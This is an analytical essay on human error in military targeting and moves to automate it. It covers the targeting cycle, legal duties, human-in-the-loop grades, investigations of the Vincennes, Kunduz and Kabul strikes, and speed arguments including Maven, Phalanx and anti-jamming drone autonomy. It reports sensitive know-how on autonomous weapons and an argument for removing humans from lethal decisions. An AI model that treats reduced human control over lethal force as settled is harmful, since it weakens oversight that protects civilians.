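# Human Error in Military Targeting and the Race to Automate It

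## What does it mean to take human error out of targeting?

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, pick a weapon, carry out the strike and check the result. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. They sometimes mistake a civilian, a friendly unit or a protected site for a lawful military target, an error called misidentification. They are also slow, and some do not want to fire when the time comes. Software can now find and rank targets, and some weapons can attack without waiting for an order, so armed forces have begun to ask whether automation can remove these failings.

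The United States has moved some way towards trying to take human error out of targeting. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg (Amoussou, 2026, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*). In the autumn Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Whether machines can remove human error depends a good deal on which error is meant and where in the process it happens.

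### The targeting cycle

Soldiers call the whole sequence the targeting cycle or the kill chain. NATO's targeting manual, *AJP-3.9*, divides it into six phases. In a hypothetical case, analysts suspect that the enemy stores rockets in a warehouse outside a town.

Before anyone looks at the warehouse, political leaders and the joint commander decide which kinds of target serve the campaign, including rocket supply. In the second phase, an analyst watches drone footage of lorries coming and going, decides that the building is a rocket store rather than an ordinary depot, and opens a file on its location, function and importance. Intelligence staff check the file. A validation board, chaired by the commander and supported by operations, intelligence and legal staff, then decides whether the warehouse fits the commander's guidance and the law. If it does, it goes on the target list, or on a restricted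 list with conditions such as striking only at night. If the analyst had found a clinic there, the building would belong on the no-strike list of protected places.

In the third phase, weapons specialists choose a munition and estimate the harm it might do to civilians nearby. The commander weighs that estimate, ranks the warehouse against other targets, and approves or cancels the attack. A crew then flies the mission and should break off if the building turns out to have no military use or if the civilian harm looks excessive. Finally, assessors judge the damage, track civilian casualties, and recommend whether to strike again.

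A person therefore makes at least seven decisions: which kinds of target to attack, what this one is, whether it is valid, which weapon to use, whether to approve the strike, whether to release the weapon and whether to attack again. The sequence is shorter when the chance to strike may soon pass. If a rocket launcher drives out of the warehouse, staff use dynamic targeting (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), usually within the current day. They may have less information about such a target, and NATO accepts that commanders may have to take more risk to hit it in time.

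Militaries can use software at any of the seven points without using it at the others. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-assisted targeting and command software, picks out objects of interest in surveillance footage, and people then decide what to do about them. A homing munition that selects its own target uses software near the end of the sequence.

### Four weaknesses, two errors

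In August 2009 a platoon of US Army Rangers was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), the leader on the ground, recalls authorising the men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

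An error like this can begin with *misperception*, as when a tired sniper looking through smoke misidentifies a shape. It can also begin with *biased reasoning*. A sniper who has just heard that the enemy is closing in may see the shape clearly but judge it to be hostile, and a leader may treat three reports as independent confirmation when the observers had been listening to one another. Either could explain the Khowst incident. A sharper sensor would help with misperception but might do little about biased reasoning.

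Armed forces also complain about slowness and unwillingness to kill, neither of which involves getting the facts wrong. *Slowness* is the time it takes to collect information, analyse it and pass it up for approval. If a headquarters needs fifteen minutes to do this, a launcher that moves after ten will escape, however willing everyone there is to strike. *Unwillingness to kill* is when a soldier has seen and reasoned correctly and had enough time, but still holds fire. *Hesitation* is broader and covers any delay or refusal that comes from doubt, fear or moral reluctance. Its causes are hard to tell apart from the outside, because a soldier who suspects that the figure in the field is a farmer behaves much like one who knows it is a fighter and cannot bring himself to shoot.

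These weaknesses lead to two opposite errors. A *wrongful attack* strikes someone or something that should not have been attacked, whether by mistake or by intent. A *missed target* is a lawful target that the force fails to recognise or strike in time. Misperception and biased reasoning cause both errors. Slowness mostly causes missed targets, though a strike based on outdated information can also hit people who have since moved into the area. Unwillingness to kill causes missed targets but occasionally prevents a wrongful attack.

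A commander who is readier to fire will miss fewer lawful targets but strike more protected ones. Suppose the commander gives a vehicle probability *p* of being a lawful target. Let *B* be the value of striking a lawful target and *C* the harm of striking a protected one. In this simple model, attacking makes sense when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). A commander who considers a wrongful attack nine times as bad as a missed target therefore needs more than 90 per cent confidence, while one who considers them equally bad needs only more than 50 per cent.

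In an example that again uses invented numbers, 100 vehicles are on a road. Forty look 95 per cent likely to be lawful targets, and 38 of them are. Another forty look 70 per cent likely, and 28 are. The last twenty look 30 per cent likely, and 6 are.

| What the force does | Attacks | Wrongful attacks | Missed targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks above 90 per cent confidence | 40 | 2 | 34 |
| Attacks above 50 per cent confidence | 80 | 14 | 6 |
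| Keeps the 90 per cent rule, but gets a sensor that sorts the middle forty perfectly | 68 | 2 | 6 |

Lowering the threshold catches 28 more lawful targets but adds 12 wrongful attacks, while the better sensor catches the same 28 without adding any. Reluctance to fire raises the threshold, whereas poor eyesight and poor inference degrade the evidence. A promise to remove all human weakness therefore combines two different changes, a lower threshold and better evidence. Only better evidence can reduce missed targets and wrongful attacks at the same time, but no sensor prevents an attack on civilians that a commander has knowingly ordered.

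### The legal duties

The law limits where commanders can set the threshold. The fullest statement of their duties is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 sets out the rule of *distinction*, which requires the parties to a war to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, at all times and to direct their operations only against military objectives. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarises the rule as allowing an attacker to directly target only combatants, fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives.

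Article 57 adds *precautions*. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack. NATO reads "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances with the information reasonably available at the time.

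Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when it is doubtful whether they are one. Article 52 has a similar rule for places such as schools and houses. In the table's terms, these rules require the attacker to accept some missed targets in order to avoid wrongful attacks, but they do not give a percentage.

Not all states have accepted this. By June 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty, but the United States and Iran had signed but not ratified it, and Israel had not signed it. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to deny that any legal presumption of civilian status existed. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the manual's drafters thought such a rule would demand more certainty than war allows. The Pentagon changed its position in 2023. Its announcement, which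 appears in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, describes a revised passage on the presumption and a new one on feasible steps to verify targets.

Some military lawyers disliked the change. The second part of the Lieber Institute's commentary *2023 DOD Manual Revision* treats the presumption as a habit left over from counterinsurgency that the armed forces ought to drop as they prepare for other kinds of war. The disagreement is only about how much doubt a decision-maker can have and still be acting in good faith. Lawfare, a site on national security law, points out that nobody now maintains that the slightest doubt forbids an attack.

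### Advice, approval and autonomy

A *decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person to approve. Tucker (2026) describes a recent example, an AI tool, in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. An *autonomous weapon*, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Warships have carried such weapons for decades, in the form of guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without anyone pulling a trigger for each shot. People disagree about where the category ends, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means.

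In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) applies to weapons the usual grades of human involvement from studies of automation. With a human *in the loop*, the machine waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human *on the loop*, it carries on unless a supervisor steps in. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can observe and correct it in time. Scharre focuses on the time between when a system starts to fail and when a person can correct it, because this limits the damage. A person who must approve each shot can stop after the first bad one. An autonomous weapon with no supervisor could, in the extreme case, keep hitting the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type might be failing in the same way.

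The public seems to care about these grades. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI, lethal and non-lethal, with varying amounts of human control. Support fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force came last in every country. But the grades describe who is formally entitled to decide, which may differ from who actually decides. A person in the loop may approve a list without time to check it, or fall into automation bias, following a machine's advice when it is wrong. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting might move too fast for the people who are supposed to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Such concerns underlie the proposed standard of *meaningful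 human control*, under which people must understand, direct and be able to stop the use of force, and answer for it.

Decision support might correct misperception and save time while leaving the decision to fire with a reluctant person. Full autonomy removes that reluctance at the moment of firing, but people still choose the training data, set the confidence at which the weapon attacks, and switch it on. The threshold in the table becomes a number that an engineer or commander set in advance, perhaps months earlier and far from the vehicles.

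### The argument for automation and the argument against

The case for automating runs as follows.

1. People who select and approve targets misidentify some of them, and are slow or unwilling to strike others.
2. Machines misidentify fewer targets, work faster and have no reluctance to overcome.
3. A rival that automates first will exploit the difference.
4. So a state that wants to be able to defend itself must automate too.

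The counterargument has the same shape.

1. Human doubt, delay and refusal prevent some wrongful attacks.
2. Machines do not supply this protection, and people who merely approve a machine's advice at speed may stop supplying it.
3. States can keep the protection without handing rivals a decisive advantage, either because the advantage is smaller than its advocates believe or because rivals can agree on limits.
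4. So states should keep people in targeting who have the time, the knowledge and the authority to say no.

Few people deny that humans err and hesitate. A machine by its nature feels no reluctance, but whether it is more accurate than a person is an empirical question, and the answer may vary with the setting. Scharre thinks autonomous systems may well outperform people under normal conditions and then fail badly when something unexpected happens. Ramos accepts part of the case for machines, granting that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome at Khowst, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. In close combat among civilians, however, Ramos wants the machine to inform the decision and a person to make it.

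The claim about rivals concerns beliefs as much as facts. Even if automation brought little advantage, states might race towards it out of mutual fear, a pattern that scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. Restraint may also be less of a disadvantage than its critics assume. *Law as “Friction”* (Schmitt and Jensen, 2026) argues that assessments of war that treat legal compliance merely as a constraint systematically misjudge its effects.

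The counterargument also has a weak point, which is its claim that hesitation protects. If soldiers held fire at random, they would spare lawful and protected targets in equal proportion, so they would avoid wrongful attacks only by missing many lawful targets as well. Hesitation is worth keeping as a form of judgement only if people hesitate more often when the target is the wrong one.

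## How do people come to kill the wrong targets?

The case for automation begins with the fact that people misidentify targets, but a machine would correct only some of the causes and might repeat the others. Three American attacks show those causes in detail, because the military investigated each one and released at least part of its findings. In 1988 a warship shot down an Iranian airliner, in 2015 a gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and in 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten members of one family.

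### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced naval radar and missile system in the world. An Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

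Writers on military AI draw opposite lessons from the case. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, writes that Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it. On this account the error was automation bias, and Kania groups the case with the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, hold that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. That would make it a case of algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

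The Navy's evidence does not fully support either version. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony minute by minute.

| Time (GMT) | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | A new aircraft 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet | Kept firing on the gunboats |
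| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator announced a possible F-14 fighter |
| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away; one officer said it might be a commercial flight |
| 0652 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain held fire and the ship repeated its radio warnings |
| 0653 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | An operator began to report that the aircraft was descending; the captain decided to fire |
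| 0654 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | The captain turned the firing key |

The Airbus climbed the whole way, and the missiles struck it at 13,500 feet.

The F-14 report came from a transponder, a device that answers a radar query with a code. The airliner was sending a type of code that both civilian and military aircraft use. An operator also briefly saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the operator had selected the airliner as it left the runway, and that his equipment kept receiving signals from the distance of the airport for almost ninety seconds while the plane flew on. A military aircraft parked there had probably sent the military code. The crew checked the airline timetable for the plane, but it had left 27 minutes late.

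The false descent is harder to explain. The petty officer who reported it had a display that would have shown the plane climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have misread the display, or called out distances that others took for altitudes. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an event unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. The crew had reason to expect an attack, since intelligence reports had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend and Iranian F-14s had just moved to Bandar Abbas. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed on the false report without looking at his own console, which showed the correct altitude.

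*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history of the incident, offers another explanation. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that the frigate USS Sides was using. The computer gave 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. On this account, when the captain asked about 4474, he got an accurate answer about the jet instead of the airliner. A Naval Postgraduate School paper, *The Vicennes incident*, also examines whether the two numbers were swapped.

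Fogarty ruled out a mix-up only on the ground that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That doesn't rule out someone looking up 4474, and his timeline records that an operator did so for five seconds at 0652, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. After the shooting, the Vincennes reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, though it had been flying at about 385. The similar speeds suggest, but don't prove, that the crew used the other aircraft's data.

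On either account, Aegis tracked the airliner correctly and people misdescribed it. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. The crew had to do that, so they had no "airliner" label to reject. Kahn and colleagues are right that the ship's data were correct, but they mistakenly say that the system had identified the plane, and Kania blames the machine for an identification that the crew made.

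Excessive trust in Aegis did play a part, but on another ship and at headquarters. Captain David Carlson commanded the Sides, about 18 miles away. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he saw that the aircraft was climbing, slow and sending out no radar signals, and he judged it harmless. When he heard that the Vincennes intended to fire, he reasoned that the crew of an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard must know something he did not, and he kept his doubts to himself. Headquarters had also approved the attack partly out of confidence in Aegis, and it had no data link to check the Vincennes's reports.

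Waiting to fire protects people only if someone uses the time to correct the mistake. Will Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes, had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited until the plane was about 11 miles away. The altitudes he heard were correct until it was about 15 miles away, but nobody corrected the F-14 label, and then he began to hear false reports that the plane was descending.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer alone. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, arguing that without the F-14 label the plane would have remained an "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it in much the same way. A standing instruction told American ships to class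 every aircraft coming out of Iran as an assumed enemy, and Crist ordered it corrected.

Rogers had also helped create the emergency. Cox recounts that Rogers had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters against standing orders, and so was fighting a gun battle beneath a civilian air route. Fogarty found no negligence, and the Navy later gave Rogers a medal.

### Kunduz and Kabul

On the night of 3 October 2015 an American AC-130U gunship was supporting US Special Forces and Afghan troops in Kunduz. The Afghans asked for a strike on a building the Taliban had occupied. The gunship fired instead on a trauma centre about 400 metres away, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF).

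The US military had the information it needed to avoid striking the MSF hospital in Kunduz. MSF had supplied the correct coordinates, and they were on the US no-strike list. But the gunship's crew did not have the list available, according to US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that the gunship took off 69 minutes early because the mission was urgent, before the crew had prepared properly. On the way, a communications system failed, so the crew could no longer exchange information with several headquarters. They had to rely on a description of the target, which the hospital roughly matched. In the dark they could see no red cross or similar emblem.

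They opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. MSF staff began calling American officials at 2:19, but the officials did not at first know which side was shooting. Messages passed through several levels of command before the Special Forces commander on the ground realised what the gunship was hitting and stopped it at about 2:38. According to Texas Public Radio (2016), MSF maintains that the attack lasted more than an hour. The military's investigators counted at least 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders (2016), as MSF is known in English, put the toll at 42, including 14 of its staff.

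People were controlling the guns throughout. Scharre argues that a person who approves each shot can stop after the first bad one. This depends on the person finding out that the shot was bad, and for half an hour nobody on the aircraft did. The investigators blamed human mistakes, poor procedures and broken equipment, and the American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that they also listed fatigue. The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but he did not call the attack a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

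The Kabul strike went wrong much more slowly. On 26 August 2021, a bombing at the city's airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Three days later, CBS News reported, officials were acting on intelligence that someone would use a Toyota Corolla in another attack. They spent eight hours following one driven by Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Confirmation Bias' Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* describes a strike cell in Qatar making a series of assumptions during that time.

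The missile killed Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them children. The youngest was two, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes*. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, later found evidence that children had been at the site two minutes before the launch. The team had therefore made two separate errors, mistaking an aid worker for a bomber and misjudging who was near him.

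The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises Said's findings on the Kabul drone strike. He blamed mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no crime and no single culprit, and in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) he called the strike an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

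The people who carried out the strike had watched the car for eight hours, while Rogers had less than four minutes. In its summary, the Pentagon makes allowances for them because they had less time than the investigators, but that is true only of the last minutes. More time did not help, because they spent it interpreting the actions of a man they already suspected. Said recommended a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation, rather than just more time.

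Said also urged reporters not to draw conclusions about other drone strikes from one that he considered very unusual. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues instead that his account raises questions about the methods behind the whole programme. The threat at the airport was exceptional, but analysts could try to infer a stranger's intentions from the way he drives around any city, and could get them wrong.

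### When every report agrees

In Khowst in 2009, Ramos authorised the fire that wounded two fellow Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos had plenty of information. The platoon had air support, working radios and experienced soldiers, and all the reports agreed.

Agreement among observers is strong evidence only when their reports are independent. Suppose a leader initially thinks a group of figures is equally likely to be hostile or friendly, and each observer is four times as likely to report "enemy" when the figures are the enemy as when they are not. Three independent reports of "enemy" raise the odds to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), a probability of over 98 per cent. If the second and third observers merely repeat the first, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. A leader who demands 90 per cent confidence should fire in the first case and hold in the second, but the reports may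 sound identical over the radio in both cases.

The same problem arose on the Vincennes, where three other crew members supported the report that the airliner was descending. Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently.

Ramos still wants a person to make the decision in close combat, because it often depends on reading intentions. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Someone at an upstairs window might be hanging out washing or aiming a rifle. Soldiers use context and social cues to tell these apart, whereas software, in Ramos's view, only compares patterns of pixels with patterns it has learned.

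The Khowst shooting fits this argument poorly, because an experienced leader used exactly this kind of judgement and was wrong. We can't tell from this case whether software would have done better with the same reports. Ramos's contrast between the orderly sky and the chaotic street also needs qualifying. In 1988, the sky over the Persian Gulf carried more than 1,000 commercial flights a week, and air corridors covered over half of the Gulf. Even there, a crew had to infer an aircraft's intentions from its height, course and radio silence.

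### How much of the harm comes from misidentification?

These cases show how misidentification happens, but not how often. Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, studied civilian casualties across American operations in Afghanistan. In *Redefining Human Control* (2018), he attributed about half of them to misidentification. Much of the remaining harm came from attacks on genuine targets that also hit civilians nearby. Identifying targets better would not protect those civilians unless the attacker also noticed them.

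Soldiers also misidentify their own side. *Who Goes There: Friend or Foe?* (1993), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that American fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 per cent. The percentage is high partly because the Iraqis killed so few Americans. If the other 113 deaths had been 1,130, the same 35 would have made up only 3 per cent of the total. Figures like these show what share of deaths misidentification caused. Calculating how often soldiers misidentify targets would also require the number of times they had a target in view and judged it correctly, which armed forces rarely record.

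Official records also miss some of the harm. The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon reports on civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths* says the newspaper repeatedly found faulty intelligence and rushed targeting in them. The newspaper's reporters also found hundreds of deaths that the military had not counted. Common Dreams reports that officials misled the public about the Kabul strike although they knew it had probably killed civilians. A comparison between human and machine error that relies on what armed forces admit will therefore understate human error.

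### Anger

Some soldiers harm people they know are civilians. In 2006 the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV) surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. About one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, by damaging their property or by hitting or kicking them unnecessarily. Those who scored high on anger, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were about twice as likely to admit this. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.

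A better sensor would not have helped the people the soldiers mistreated. In the model of the commander deciding whether to fire on a vehicle, stress and fatigue distort *p*, the estimated chance that the target is lawful. Anger can reduce *C*, the weight a soldier gives to harming the wrong person, so that weaker evidence seems good enough. If *C* falls to zero, the soldier no longer cares whether the target is lawful. The two effects are sometimes hard to separate, because a soldier who has just lost a friend may honestly see a threat where a calmer one would see a farmer.

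MHAT IV cannot show how many killings anger causes, since most of what its respondents admitted to was much less serious. The link with anger does not prove causation either, because heavy fighting may produce both anger and opportunities for abuse. Reluctance to report comrades may help explain why such cases stay hidden, as only 55 per cent of the soldiers and 40 per cent of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

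### What a machine would remove and what it would inherit

Software does not tire, panic or take revenge, and it can check every reading. A simple program on the Vincennes could have compared the spoken reports with the recorded track and warned that the plane was climbing. At Kunduz a program could have checked the aim point against the no-strike list, but only if someone had loaded the list before take-off, because the crew lost contact with headquarters on the way. Software might also have spotted the children in Kabul, although whether it would do so more reliably than people is a separate question. In all three cases the military held the correct information, or at least evidence of it, but the people firing did not use it. These cases are the strongest evidence in the record for automation, but they support a warning to the crew at least as well as they support a weapon that fires by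 itself.

Automation would leave other causes of error in place. The Kabul strike started with a tip about a Corolla, and a program searching for that car would also have found a Corolla, whether or not it was the right one. If engineers trained the program on analysts' past judgements about suspicious driving, it would reproduce the analysts' assumptions and could apply them to every car in the city at once. If ten copies of the same software agreed about a target, they would provide no more independent confirmation than three soldiers repeating one another over the radio.

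Software would also apply whatever rules its users gave it. An automated Vincennes that followed the standing instruction would have classed the Airbus as an assumed enemy as soon as it left the runway, however accurately the ship measured its climb. The ship's computer already had a similar rule, which labelled unidentified aircraft as assumed enemies if they flew above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. People had chosen those limits, and the Airbus flew too low and too slow to trigger the rule.

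## Why do armed forces see slowness and hesitation as weaknesses?

On 17 May 1987, a little over a year before the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the crew of another American warship in the Gulf, the frigate USS Stark, made the opposite error. They tracked an approaching Iraqi jet but did not treat it as a threat. The jet fired two Exocet missiles. The Stark carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can shoot down missiles by itself, but the crew had left it on standby. Both missiles hit the ship before anyone aboard fired a shot, and thirty-seven sailors died.

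A target that one side misses may shoot first, so delay and doubt can get a force's own people killed. Officers who want faster targeting usually start their argument with this danger, and they also draw on a theory of combat.

### The decision loop

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described combat as a cycle. Each side observes what is happening, orients itself by fitting the observations into a picture of the situation, decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. Soldiers call this the OODA loop, after the initials. Boyd drew partly on the Korean War, in which American F-86 pilots did well against MiG-15s that could climb faster. He thought one reason was that the F-86 pilots had a better view and could switch between manoeuvres more quickly.

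Suppose one headquarters takes ten minutes to go round the loop and its opponent takes thirty. By the time the slower side's order takes effect, the information behind it is half an hour old and the faster side has acted three times. If the slower side skips checks to catch up, its picture of the battle becomes less accurate. Boyd expected such a force to become confused and stop working as an organised whole, perhaps well before it had lost most of its equipment.

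An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, argues that AI software can cut the time for observing and orienting almost to nothing, but a person at the "decide" step of the loop still needs about as long as before. In a hypothetical headquarters, gathering and interpreting information takes 25 minutes and deciding takes 5. If software reduces the 25 minutes to one, the loop shrinks from 30 minutes to 6, and the person's share of the time rises from a sixth to five-sixths. An enemy who let the machine decide could complete the loop in little more than a minute.

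The article's best evidence comes from computer security. It cites an industry tracker that puts the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it at about a year in 2021 and less than a day in 2026. A defender who waits for a person to approve every repair may be attacked before the flaw is fixed. But a bad repair rarely kills anyone, and the article concedes that nobody has yet gathered the evidence needed to trust machines with most lethal decisions. It still maintains that a force under full human control would lose to an opponent working at machine speed.

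Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI helped American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react" (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote *Project Maven* (2026), a history of the programme that produced the Maven Smart System. She told Hendrix (2026) in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Pentagon officials expect a future war in which both sides' AI works faster than people can think.

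Boyd cared about more than speed. In *Science, Strategy and War* (2007), the Dutch air force officer Frans Osinga argues that the popular version leaves out most of what Boyd said about orientation. If a headquarters has a false picture of the situation, going through the loop faster will lead it to make more decisions based on that picture.

### More footage than anyone can watch

Some of the delay comes before anyone has a decision to make. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and nobody looked at some of it. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses one case in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot.

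Satellites produce far more. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told the Washington think tank CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* repeats the estimate. At that rate, Maxar would have needed about 31,000 analysts to keep up.

Information also sat in systems that did not work together, so analysts sometimes had to compare printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its first years, said people had spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. By 2024 the version of Maven used in the Middle East drew on 179 sources. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything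 app*.

Software can help here even if it is not very accurate. If it flags the two minutes of a ten-hour recording in which a lorry appears, an analyst can check footage that might otherwise have gone unwatched. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, describes a live American raid in which an early Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed, although more than half of its detections were wrong at that stage.

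Of all the arguments for speed, the need to clear the backlog of unwatched footage involves giving up the least human judgement. No one was weighing a decision while the footage sat unwatched, so clearing it takes nothing away from the person who decides. This argument supports using software to find and sort possible targets, but it has no bearing on whether a machine should also approve them.

### Seconds to impact

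In missile defence the decision itself has to be fast. A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close to the ship. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see it is roughly

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. A radar 20 metres up can see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. If the missile travels at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the crew has 92 seconds. At 800 metres a second it has about 35. The Phalanx is a last resort that engages missiles within roughly a kilometre and a half, so it has about 5 seconds against the slower missile and 2 against the faster one.

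No officer can study a radar track, ask for permission and give an order in 2 seconds, and an attacker may send several missiles at once. The Phalanx therefore searches, tracks, fires and checks the result by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes settings on the larger Aegis system that range from human approval of each launch to Auto-Special. In Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that fits rules the crew entered beforehand, unless the crew stops it.

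Before a ship enters dangerous waters, its officers decide what combination of speed, height and direction will count as an attack. They can make this decision calmly and with advice, but they do not yet know what will appear on the radar.

Navies accept the arrangement because the alternative may be no defence at all, as on the Stark. A missile also has nobody inside it, and few civilian aircraft fly towards a warship just above the waves at close to the speed of sound. The case for the arrangement is weaker if the rules are broad enough to include airliners such as Iran Air Flight 655.

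### When the link breaks

In Ukraine, the problem is the connection between the person and the weapon. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, credits drones with about that share of battlefield strikes. Many are small first-person-view drones, which pilots steer by radio while watching live video from the drone's camera. A jammer drowns the radio signal in noise, and the pilot loses the picture. Jamming works best just before impact, when the drone is near the jammer, far from its pilot, and low enough for trees or buildings to block the signal.

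One remedy is to let the drone fly the last stretch itself. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the picture is still good, and a small onboard computer then tracks that patch of the image and steers towards it, with or without a signal. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that such software can lock on to a target from about one kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, and from two kilometres in ideal conditions. A pilot quoted in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) described a strike on what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, which he thought would have been impossible without the software.

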